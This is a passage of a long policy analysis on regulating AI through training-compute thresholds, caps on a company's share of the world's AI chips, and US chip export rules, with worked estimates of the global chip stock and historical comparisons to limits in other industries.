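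With distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. If the same ratio held for a model trained on 10^26 FLOP, the copy would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the European threshold. The laws and proposals differ on whether the larger model's training should count towards the copy's total. If it doesn't count, the threshold covers the first model with a given capability but may miss the smaller copies, which a criminal could run more easily.

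### Whether a growing count is a fault

Defenders of fixed thresholds can accept the forecasts but deny that they show a problem. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous no matter how capable the most advanced models are, so if a hundred models can do this, a law that covers all of them is working as intended.

This is a good reply to the complaint that too many models will pass the threshold, if the danger is absolute in this way and starts near the threshold. The second condition is harder to meet. Kumar and Manning forecast that slightly more than half of the models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 will be below 10^26. If serious danger began only at 10^26, the AI Act's threshold would cover those models unnecessarily. Their developers could try to rebut the presumption, but the European Commission would have to review each case.

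The number of models also overstates the workload. About a dozen companies trained the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of them. A company can reuse much of its safety procedures for its next model, and a regulator who knows the company can read its second report faster. The burden would become serious if hundreds of new developers crossed the threshold, but neither forecast covers the number of developers.

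However, the reply doesn't justify keeping the number fixed. If the danger lies in a certain capability, the threshold has to fall as that capability takes less compute. Suppose that the capability needed 10^26 FLOP at the start. After three years it would need 3.7 × 10^24 at the older estimate of algorithmic progress, and 4.6 × 10^23 at Ho and colleagues' central estimate. Chips would be cheaper by then too, so the cost of reaching the capability would fall from $139 million to:

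$139 million / (2.2 × 27) = $2.3 million at 3 times a year
$139 million / (2.2 × 216) = $290,000 at 6 times a year

Many start-ups and some university groups could pay the first of these sums, and far more could pay the second. If a regulator lowered the threshold to keep covering the dangerous capability, the law would apply to all of them, and the exemption for small developers would disappear. Leaving it at 10^26 would still cover new frontier models, which may have more dangerous abilities, but would miss models that reach the capability the law was written for with less compute. The argument from absolute danger therefore works best for a year or two after lawmakers choose the number, before better methods greatly reduce the compute needed for that capability.

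A fixed ceiling goes out of date in a different way, because no model is supposed to exceed it. As budgets grow, more organisations could afford to break it. At the prices above, reaching Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP would cost $1.4 billion today and about $630 million in three years. Algorithmic progress would also make models just below the limit more capable every year.

A ceiling might slow some of the progress that would otherwise undermine it, though. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that if many improvements in methods help only at large scale, developers may struggle to keep making them quickly without also training larger models. But the evidence comes mostly from experiments with very small models, and gains from better data or distillation might continue under a ceiling.

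## Whether a company's share can be measured well enough to enforce a cap

A share cap keeps pace with bigger budgets and better chips, but only if a regulator can measure the world's compute stock. A developer can calculate its training compute from its own plans. To calculate its share of the world's compute, it also has to know what everyone else holds. If F is the company's stock and O is everyone else's, then:

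share = F / (F + O)

A company knows its own chip stock well, although it may not want to disclose it. The other chips belong to owners in many countries, some of whom hide what they have. The regulator must also measure the company's total and everyone else's in the same unit, so it needs a rule for adding up chips with different strengths.

### Adding up different chips

Nvidia's H100 and H20 rank in opposite orders on two reasonable measures. Nvidia designed the H20 for China and made it much slower at arithmetic than the H100, to comply with US export controls. But the H20 has slightly higher memory bandwidth, which is the speed at which a chip can read data from its memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100's bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second, while the H20's is about 4. Suppose that one company owned a million H100s, another owned a million H20s, and no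 other chips existed. The first company's share would depend on the measure:

| Measure | H100 | H20 | Share of the company with H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 87% |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 46% |

The better measure depends on what the chips are used for. Training keeps a chip busy with arithmetic, so TPP is a fair guide to training capacity. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token, and memory bandwidth often limits the speed. If a cap is meant to limit how many AI workers one company can run, bandwidth may be the better measure.

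Counting in H100-equivalents has the same weakness as TPP because it also uses peak operations per second. It treats an H200 as equal to an H100, although the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* argues that operations per second is the most useful single measure but calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance.

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an alternative called the Inference Performance Index. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model carries out long tasks as an agent, accounting for memory and the connections between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's stock in mid-2026 by peak operations, but about 73% by the index.

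A company's share could therefore change a great deal with the unit. Suppose that two companies each have 20% of the world's stock by peak operations, but one owns only Blackwells and the other owns none. If their chips are otherwise typical, their shares by the index are:

20% × 73/50 = 29%
20% × 27/50 = 11%

A regulator would find peak operations easier to defend in court because anyone can look them up, while the index depends on an assumed workload and a model of how chips behave. In a test with the language model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half its calculated throughput. But any single measure gives a company near the cap a reason to buy chips that score low on it, much as the export rules gave Nvidia a reason to design the H20.

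### Estimates of the world's stock

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI. The total of 15 million H100-equivalents used in earlier examples dates from January 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May, estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. It also implies that about 12 million had been sold by mid-2025. The stock, measured by peak operations, grew 2.6-fold over the following year, which would bring the total to about 31 million by mid-2026.

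Nvidia supplies most of this compute but doesn't consistently publish how many chips it sells, so Epoch AI estimates the number from Nvidia's revenue. It splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. It estimates that an H100 or H200 sold for an average of $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024. At those prices, $10 billion of revenue could represent between 312,500 and 400,000 chips.

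A statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, allows a check. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, the model's net shortfall is:

0.46 million × 2.5 − 0.3 million = 0.85 million H100-equivalents

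That is about 5% of the 16 million sold worldwide by then, which is a good result for a method based on guessed prices. The evidence for other suppliers is weaker. For Google's chips, Epoch AI estimates what Google paid its partner Broadcom and divides that by a price estimated from production costs. For Huawei's, it relies on outside analysts. It has least confidence in its figures for Amazon. Most of its 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. Adding the chips together cancels some of these errors, but not those with a common cause.

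The total also depends on when a chip starts to count. Chips can take weeks or months to go from the seller to a working data centre. If that takes one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were operating at the end of 2025, and if it takes two quarters, about 12 million were. The regulator has to apply the same rule to the company and the rest of the world. Dividing Google's roughly 4 million operating chips by the 20 million sold worldwide would give it a share of 20%, while dividing all 5 million of its chips, operating or not, by the 16 million operating worldwide would give 31%.

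Even an exact total would soon be out of date. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the stock grows by 27% in three months, so a company that had 20% of the total last quarter would have less than 16% now if it added no chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

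Researchers can also count data centres instead of sales. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, takes this approach and finds about 75% of the computing power in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. But according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a later version of the dataset, maintained by Epoch AI, covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world total. The dataset is useful for studying trends in large clusters, but it would be unusable as the total for a share cap, because a company with 4% of the world's chips could appear to have 20% or more if all its sites were included.

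### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about a quarter of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If that is right, Google is already above a 20% cap. The table combines this figure with Epoch AI's estimates for other owners.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of the 20 million sold |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% |
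| Meta | 2.3 million | 11.5% |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company | 852,000 | 4.3% |
| xAI | About 550,000 | 2.8% |
| All Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | Just over 1 million | Just over 5% |

Dividing Nvidia's chips among their owners takes more guesswork than estimating the total. Nvidia has said that its five largest customers bring in slightly over half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each of them buys. Epoch AI divides this revenue using analysts' estimates, then checks the results against companies' investment spending. In August 2024, Bloomberg's analysts put Alphabet, Google's parent company, at 7% of Nvidia's revenue and Amazon at 6%, but by January 2025 they had changed their estimates to 5.6% for Alphabet and 7.5% for Amazon.

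About a quarter of Nvidia's compute has no identified owner. Much of it probably belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies, none of which is near a 20% cap. They would matter to a regulator mainly if a large company secretly controlled several of them.

Epoch AI also assigns ownership without legal criteria. For instance, it attributes the Colossus 2 data centre entirely to xAI, although outside investors own part of it. A court would need a rule for such joint ventures, especially if companies started using them to stay under the cap.

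### Rented, smuggled and retired chips

Whether Google's share is above 20% depends on who a rule holds responsible for rented chips. Google says that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. If a cap excluded that half, Google's share would fall to about 12.5%. But the cloud business also runs Google's own Gemini models for corporate customers, so the regulator would have to separate this work from ordinary rentals.

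Counting each chip towards both its owner and its main user would cover most rentals, but some arrangements involve more than two companies. Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them to its own customers. It also runs OpenAI's models for customers on its own cloud, and OpenAI receives some of the revenue without controlling the chips. Counting the chips used for this towards OpenAI would raise its estimated total of 1.7 million H100-equivalents by about 25%, and possibly by as much as 50%.

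Shares of use can also change quickly. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. That contract shifted the use of 1.5% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 from one developer to another. A regulator who checked users once a year could miss most of such a contract's term.

Smuggling has less effect on a cap than its secrecy suggests, because Nvidia's revenue already includes the smuggled chips. Estimates therefore count them in the world total but assign them to the wrong owners. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into China in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 400,000 that Chinese customers had bought officially since 2022. The evidence comes mainly from indictments and press reports, and Epoch AI's median is somewhat higher than other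 researchers' estimates.

Chips that China makes itself are harder to count, because their makers' sales may be missing from the total. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because information is so scarce. Estimates of China's share also measure different things. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the compute sold, according to ownership data, while customs and production records suggest that about 10% of the compute since 2022 has ended up in China.

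Even a large error in the estimate of China's chips changes an American company's share only a little. Suppose a company has 4 million of the world's estimated 20 million H100-equivalents, and China has 2 million instead of the estimated 1 million. If the extra million are Chinese chips that nobody had counted, the world total is 21 million and the company's share is 19%, not 20%.

Retired chips are a small problem while the stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI's totals include every chip sold since it began counting, whether or not it still works. If total sales to date grow by a factor of g each year, the fraction of the compute that is more than three years old is:

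1 / g³

When total AI computing power triples each year, as it did in 2025, only 4% of it is more than three years old. If growth slowed to 1.3-fold a year, that share would eventually reach 46%, and a regulator would need to know which chips their owners had scrapped.

### What a regulator could do with an uncertain share

A company with 3 million of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents has a share of 20%. Suppose that the regulator knows the company's stock exactly but that the total could be 30% higher or lower. The total is then between 10.5 million and 19.5 million, so the share is between:

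3 / 19.5 = 15.4%
3 / 10.5 = 28.6%

An uncertainty of 30% is a reasonable illustration for today's data. Installation could take anywhere from no time to two quarters, so the operating total could be anywhere from 12 million to 20 million, or 25% either side of the midpoint. Any error in the sales figures would add to that uncertainty.

Because the range is so wide, the number of chips a company can hold depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove a breach beyond serious doubt, it has to use the highest plausible total, and the company can hold 20% of 19.5 million chips, or 3.9 million. If the company must prove that it complies, it has to use the lowest plausible total and can hold only 20% of 10.5 million, or 2.1 million. Under the first rule, if the true total were 10.5 million, a company could hold 37% of it, well above the 20% cap, and three companies could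 own all the world's compute.

A court could instead ask which side is more likely to be right, as courts usually do in civil cases. It would then rule based on the central estimate, but a company whose estimated share was slightly above 20% would be almost as likely to have complied as not. Making that company sell billions of dollars' worth of chips would be hard to justify.

The regulator could also set a threshold at each end of the range. A company with more than 2.1 million chips would have to open its records to inspectors, and one with more than 3.9 million would have to reduce its stock. This would avoid punishing companies on doubtful evidence, but the cap would be less strict than it looks. The regulator would have to know the total to within 5% to narrow the range to about one percentage point either side of 20%.

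Some errors cancel, however, because a company's chips are part of the total. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Taking the central figure as 4 million and leaving everything else unchanged, Google's share would be between:

4.1 / 19.1 = 21.5%
5.5 / 20.5 = 26.8%

Google would exceed a 20% cap in either case. But if Google's figure were exactly 5 million and the total were uncertain by 30%, its share could be anywhere from 19.2% to 35.7%, so it might not exceed the cap. A regulator should therefore estimate the share directly and check how each error affects both the company's figure and the total.

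### A limit that depends on other companies

Even with perfect measurements, a company at the cap couldn't decide alone how many chips to buy. The cap requires:

F / (F + O) ≤ s

Multiplying both sides by F + O and collecting the terms in F gives:

F × (1 − s) ≤ s × O, and therefore F ≤ O × s/(1 − s)

Under a 20% cap, the company may hold at most one chip for every four held by everyone else combined, so once it reaches the cap, it can add only one chip for every four that they add.

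The limit falls when others retire chips, and it could also fall when the regulator corrects its statistics. Suppose the company has 3 million H100-equivalents and the others are thought to have 12 million. If the regulator found it had counted a million of the others' chips twice, the company's limit would drop to 2.75 million. New purchases far outweigh such changes while the industry is growing as fast as it has been. The problem would therefore be most serious in a slump, when the company would also have trouble finding buyers for its excess chips.

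Rivals could deliberately hold a company back by not building. With one company at a 20% cap, this is an expensive tactic, because they would have to give up four chips to deny it one. It gets cheaper as more companies reach the cap. If k companies are at the cap and the rest of the world has R chips, the total is kF + R, and each company at the cap holds:

F = s × (kF + R), and therefore F = R × s/(1 − ks)

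| Companies at a 20% cap | Chips each may add if the rest of the world adds 1 million |
|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 |
| 2 | 333,000 |
| 3 | 500,000 |
| 4 | 1 million |

If four companies were at the cap and a fifth cancelled an order for a million chips, the four could no longer buy 4 million chips between them. If five companies had exactly 20% each, none could buy first without breaking the cap, so they would all have to expand at the same moment. Competition authorities would normally be suspicious of rivals who coordinated their investment like this.

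A company could also raise its own limit by helping others buy chips. If it financed a friendly cloud company's purchase of 400,000 chips, it could add 100,000 itself. That might spread computing power more widely, as the cap is meant to do, or it might give the company influence over all 500,000. The outcome would depend on how well the regulator could detect when a company controls chips it doesn't own.

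### Reports and registries

A regulator could remove much of the uncertainty by making sellers report their deliveries. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei together design the large majority of the world's AI chips by computing power, and all but Huawei are American. If the four American companies reported how many chips of each model they delivered, nobody would have to guess prices.

Suppose such reports gave an exact count for 19 million of the world's estimated 20 million H100-equivalents, and the remaining million were Chinese-made chips whose true number could be between half and double the estimate. The total would be between 19.5 million and 21 million. A company with 4 million would have a share between 19.0% and 20.5%, a range narrow enough for most enforcement decisions.

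Chip sellers often don't know who will own their chips, because they deliver many of them to companies that assemble servers. The regulator would therefore need reports from owners too. The 2023 US executive order required reports only on data centres with a capacity of about 100,000 H100s or more, so a company could have kept 3 million H100s in 31 smaller data centres without reporting any of them. To enforce a share cap, the regulator would need reports on each company's total computing capacity, including its smaller data centres.

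CoreWeave's accounts suggest that reporting by owners works. This public company has disclosed its number of chips and its electrical capacity, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for its stock is only 811,000 to 866,000 H100-equivalents. Electrical capacity offers a further check. A large data centre in Texas has about 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would support 734,000, about 6% fewer than the 781,000 Epoch AI estimates it had installed. An inspector could use the same method to find a company that had declared far fewer chips than its power supply suggested.

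Such checks would be needed because a company near the cap would have a reason to understate its own stock of chips, or to report old chips as retired while still running them. Its rivals would also have a reason to understate their stocks, since this would lower the company's limit.

A chip registry would go further by tracking each chip after its sale. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international version in which every chip would have a unique number and its owner would have to record each resale, move and retirement. Inspectors could then compare the records with the chips in a data centre. This might help with cases like that of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia.

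The registry would omit chips sold before it started unless their owners registered them. But if the total compute ever sold kept growing 2.6-fold a year, those chips would make up only 15% of it after two years. The registry would help less with rented chips, because it would show who owned a chip but not whose models ran on it. The regulator would also need the rental contracts to find that out.

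The most serious gap in the data would come from countries that refused to take part. A global cap can work without Chinese data only while China's own chips are a small part of the world's stock. If the unreported chips grew to 6 million out of 20 million, and the regulator knew their number only to within 30%, the company with 4 million could have a share anywhere from 18.3% to 22.0%. Some US export rules avoid this problem by setting percentages of a company's own sales or computing power, which it can report without knowing the world total.

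## Share limits in United States chip export rules

Two US export rules have set percentage limits on AI computing power. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 limited the share of its own computing power that an approved company could place in most foreign countries. A January 2026 rule caps exports of certain chips to China at half of what American customers have received. Neither rule limits a company's share of the world's computing power. A company with 90% of the world's AI chips could have complied with the Diffusion rule by keeping enough of them in the United States, and the 2026 rule covers chip sales, not ownership.

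### Where an approved company could put its chips

The Diffusion rule required a licence to send large numbers of advanced chips to most countries. A company based in the United States or one of 18 close allies could avoid applying for each shipment by becoming a "Universal Verified End User", a status for companies that met high security standards. In return, it had to accept limits on where it placed its chips. Each was a percentage of the company's own AI computing power worldwide:

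| Limit | For a company with 2 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| At most 25% outside the United States and the close allies | 500,000 |
| At most 7% in any one country outside that group | 140,000 |
| At least 50% in the United States (American companies only) | 1 million |

A company would have needed at least four countries to use its whole allowance of 500,000, because three countries at 140,000 each would total only 420,000.

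Once a company reached 7% in a country, it could expand there only by expanding elsewhere. To add 10,000 chips in that country, it would need this many more in total:

10,000 / 0.07 = 142,857

The 10,000 chips count toward this total, so the company would have to add about 133,000 elsewhere. If it were an American company with exactly half of its chips in the United States, at least 71,000 of the new chips would have to go there.

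The limit could also fall. If the company retired 100,000 old chips in the United States, its total would drop to 1.9 million and its limit in each country to 133,000. In a country where it had been at the limit, it would then have 7,000 chips too many. The company could foresee this because it chose to retire the chips. Under a cap on world share, it could also go over its limit because a rival retired chips.

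### Fixed allocations in the same rule

The Diffusion rule used fixed numbers for buyers without this status. According to the White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), buyers without any approved status could together import the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips into each country outside the group of allies. A government could double this to 100,000 by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security. Companies based outside the allied countries could apply for a separate national status to buy up to 320,000 over two years, except those based in countries the United States considered a security concern, such as China.

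An approved company with 2 million chips could therefore place almost three times as many in one country as all the buyers there without approved status could import combined. The 7% limit also applied to each company separately, so five companies of that size could have placed 700,000 chips in the same country without any of them exceeding it.

Under the 7% limit, a company needed about 714,000 chips in total to place 50,000 in one country. A smaller company with 200,000 chips could place only 14,000.

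A company's 7% limit would also have grown with its stock of computing power, while the country's allocation would have stayed at 50,000 H100-equivalents until officials changed it. If the company's stock grew 2.6-fold in a year, as the world's recently has, its limit would rise from 140,000 to 364,000 H100-equivalents. Because the country's allocation was for computing power, it would cover fewer chips as chips improved. If an Nvidia Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, 50,000 H100-equivalents is 20,000 Blackwells.

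### The reasons for the percentages

The Biden administration wanted other countries to run their AI on American technology, but it wanted to keep the most important computing in the United States. The White House said that approved companies could expand "rapidly and flexibly" while frontier training stayed in the country. Percentage caps suited both aims because a company's allowance abroad would grow with its business, but only if it kept building at home.

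The Bureau of Industry and Security based the rule on the risk that advanced models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks or mass surveillance. It wanted to control both the models and the large chip clusters that could train them, and it hoped to make smuggling harder.

The percentages wouldn't have prevented large training runs abroad. At 40% utilisation, 140,000 H100s can perform 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than the estimate for Grok-3, the largest model on Epoch AI's public list. The rule required an American company to keep at least half of its computing power at home and place no more than 7% in any one non-allied country, so the company would always have at least seven times as much at home as in any such country. This protected a relative lead, which officials needed if they wanted the largest models to stay in the United States.

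John Villasenor argued in a Brookings Institution commentary, *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), that the restrictions would damage the US lead in AI they were supposed to protect. Countries that couldn't buy enough American chips would have a reason to look for other suppliers.

This objection applies more to the fixed allocations than to the percentages. A country that wanted 200,000 chips would have exceeded its allocation of 50,000, but two cloud companies with 2 million chips each could have supplied them from data centres in the country. Some governments would have disliked depending on American companies to run those data centres. Other suppliers also had little to offer in the short term. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that China will produce the equivalent of only 390,000 H200s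 in 2026, fewer than the United States has allowed it to import.

### Repeal and replacement

The government never enforced the percentages, so nobody knows how well they would have worked. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Companies and allied governments had objected to the rule.

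The formal repeal took another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that companies were unsure in the meantime which parts of the Diffusion rule were still valid. A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, removes most of the Diffusion rule. The percentage limits were conditions of its approval programme for data centres, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that this programme is among the parts removed.

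The new rule relies on a fixed number instead. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. In H100s, this is:

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 758

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. Unlike the Diffusion rule's percentages, it addresses the risk that Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they aren't allowed to import. About 300 Blackwells already reach the threshold, and as with other fixed thresholds, fewer chips will be needed to reach it as chips improve.

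Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Shipments to American companies there are exempt if the exporter reports them. American companies no longer face a 7% limit, so one of them could place 20% of its chips in Malaysia. The government is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

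### Half of American shipments

The case-by-case review in the January 2026 rule covers Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. To qualify for it, a supplier has to show that the TPP exported to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the TPP shipped to customers in the United States for use there. Both totals are for the same product, and the American one runs from the product's launch to the date of the application:

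TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped for use in the United States

Since every chip of one model has the same TPP, a supplier can export at most one to China for every two it ships in the United States. If American customers had received 1.7 million H200s, China could receive 850,000. A supplier that had already exported 800,000 could get approval for 50,000 more, and would then have to ship another 100,000 in the United States before exporting the next 50,000.

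The American total counts past shipments rather than chips in use, so it can't fall, and a supplier can't end up over the limit when its customers retire old chips. A chip designed only for the Chinese market would have an American total of zero, so it couldn't meet the condition. The rule also covers only products that were on sale in the United States when the government published it.

These details make the limit nearly fixed in practice. CNAS notes that American buyers switched to better chips in early 2025 and have bought few H200s since, so the American total has almost stopped growing. If the government applied the same percentage to a chip still selling well, the limit would rise every month.

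The 50% limit is also less strict than a legal ban. If an application doesn't meet the conditions, the government reviews it under the old policy, which normally leads to refusal but allows approval. CNAS describes the rule as a statement of current policy because the administration can change it at any time.

### The estimate for China

Nvidia doesn't publish its American H200 sales, so CNAS had to estimate them. It started with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025. Customers began using H200s only in the second quarter of 2024, and from this CNAS inferred that about 2 million of the 4.3 million were H200s. It assumed that 85% of these went to the United States:

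2 million × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

AMD's MI325X adds a little. CNAS puts total sales of this chip at the equivalent of 97,000 H200s, which brings the limit to:

2.097 million × 0.85 × 0.5 = 891,000

If the government approved every chip type the rule covers, including the H100, the total would be about 2.3 million H200-equivalents. CNAS expects only the H200 and the MI325X to be approved, because those are the chips subject to a 25% tariff when they pass through the United States.

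The 85% figure is the weakest part of the estimate. It comes from a dataset of AI supercomputers in which the United States had 74.4% of the world's computing power in early 2025 and other countries except China had 11.5%. The American share without China is therefore:

74.4 / (74.4 + 11.5) = 87%

CNAS rounds this down slightly. The dataset covers only a fraction of the world's chips and combines all chip types, while the rule depends on the American share of H200s alone. If that share were 70%, the limit for H200s would be 700,000. An error in the figure of 2 million H200s sold would matter as much. If 1.5 million were sold, 85% of them in the United States, the limit would be about 640,000.

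The 50% figure is also misleading about how much computing power China could get. An H200 counts as one H100 when chips are rated by peak operations, so 850,000 H200s equal only about 4% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. They would still nearly double the stock that Epoch AI estimates Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled chips.

### Who supplies the figures

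The applicant supplies the number of chips shipped in the United States and the evidence that exports will stay within the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of what applicants certify, by any method it considers appropriate. It doesn't specify an audit of sales records or require the applicant to publish the totals.

Independent laboratories in the United States must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves. They check the chips' specifications, such as speed and memory bandwidth, but don't count how many chips American customers have received. A supplier that overstated its American shipments by 200,000 chips could export 100,000 too many, and the tests wouldn't reveal it.

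A supplier may not know its American total exactly, because only chips for use in the United States count. Nvidia delivers many of its chips to companies that build servers for others, and an American cloud company might install some of its H200s in Europe. A server maker applying for the licence would know only its own sales, so it would need the total from Nvidia.

CNAS calls the rule's safeguards almost entirely unenforceable, but its detailed criticism is mainly about conditions other than the 50% limit. It doubts that exporters can keep chips away from the Chinese military, or show that production for China doesn't delay American orders when factories are already short of capacity. The 50% limit is easier to check than either of those conditions, because officials could compare Nvidia's figures with its invoices and its customers' records.

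Press reports raise doubts about how carefully officials check these applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a *New York Times* investigation that found the registered address of New Matrix, an approved buyer, was an empty building. These reports concern the vetting of buyers, and there appears to be no public evidence that anyone misreported shipments.

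### What China received

China's own restrictions held back imports well before the 50% limit could. In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing wanted its technology companies to buy Chinese chips and approved imports only case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under this system in August. Each had American permission to buy up to about 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

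By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes both figures to Reuters. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips held there should count towards the limit and would take up about 70% of CNAS's figure of 850,000.

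Nvidia's revenue is hard to reconcile with the Reuters figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this may include products other than the H200. Epoch AI estimates that the average price of an H100 or H200 in 2024 was $25,000 to $32,000. At that price, $2.4 billion would pay for 75,000 to 96,000 chips, and 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion to $19 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips as sales, or the Reuters figure may be too high. Both the Reuters figure and the number implied by Nvidia's revenue are below CNAS's estimate of the export limit.

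On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The 50% limit appears to remain in force, since Morrison Foerster doesn't list it among the main changes in the November rule.

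### Totals that a company can count

Both rules avoid the main problem with a cap on world share, because their denominators come from the regulated company's own business:

| Limit | What it restricts | Denominator | Who can count the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% in the Diffusion rule | A company's computing power in one country | All the computing power the company owns | The company |
| 50% in the January 2026 rule | Exports of one product to China and Macau | American shipments of that product since launch | The supplier, if it knows where customers use the chips |
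| 20% share cap (hypothetical) | A company's computing power | The world's compute stock | Nobody exactly |

A company with 2 million chips can calculate that its 7% limit is 140,000 chips without knowing what its rivals own. It can also plan ahead, since the limit changes only when its own holdings do. A regulator can check the figure against one company's accounts and data centres, without data from China.

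A company that counts its own total has a reason to overstate it. If the company with 2 million chips claimed to have 2.2 million, its limit in each country would appear to be 154,000, and it could place 7.7% of its real total there. Inspectors could check for this by asking the company to show them the chips it claims to have. This is usually easier than finding hidden chips, which they would have to do under a cap on world share.

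The company can also raise its limit legally by increasing the denominator. Under the Diffusion rule, it could do so by building more data centres at home, as officials wanted, or by buying a competitor whose chips were all in the United States. If a company with 2 million chips bought one with 1 million, its limit in each country would rise from 140,000 to 210,000 chips, although the merger would add none to the world's stock.

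Limits set as a percentage of a company's own holdings can't prevent concentration. If a company's share of the world's compute grew from 10% to 40% while the total stayed the same, a 7% limit would let it place four times as many chips in each country as before.

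## How fixed limits and share limits have aged in other industries

The percentages in the AI Diffusion rule never took effect, and the 50% limit on chip exports dates only from January 2026, so neither shows how such a limit ages. US regulators have much longer experience with limits on computers, banks, radio spectrum and cable television, some of which were fixed numbers and others percentages.

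| What the rule covers | Limit | Denominator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports of fast computers | 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1992 | None | Officials raised it almost a thousandfold, then replaced the measure in 2006 |
| Strict bank supervision | $50 billion in assets | None | Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018 |
| A mobile operator's radio spectrum | 45 MHz in any one area | None at first, later all suitable spectrum in the area | It expired in 2003, and officials now review deals above about one-third |
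| A cable company's customers | 30% | All US subscribers to multichannel television | A court rejected it in 2001 and 2009 |
| Bank acquisitions | 10% of deposits and 10% of liabilities | All insured US deposits; the liabilities of all financial companies | Both limits remain in force |

### Fast computers

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the computer limit back to 1992, when exporters needed a licence for any computer faster than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The government wanted to keep such machines away from foreign weapons programmes, which could use them to simulate nuclear explosions.

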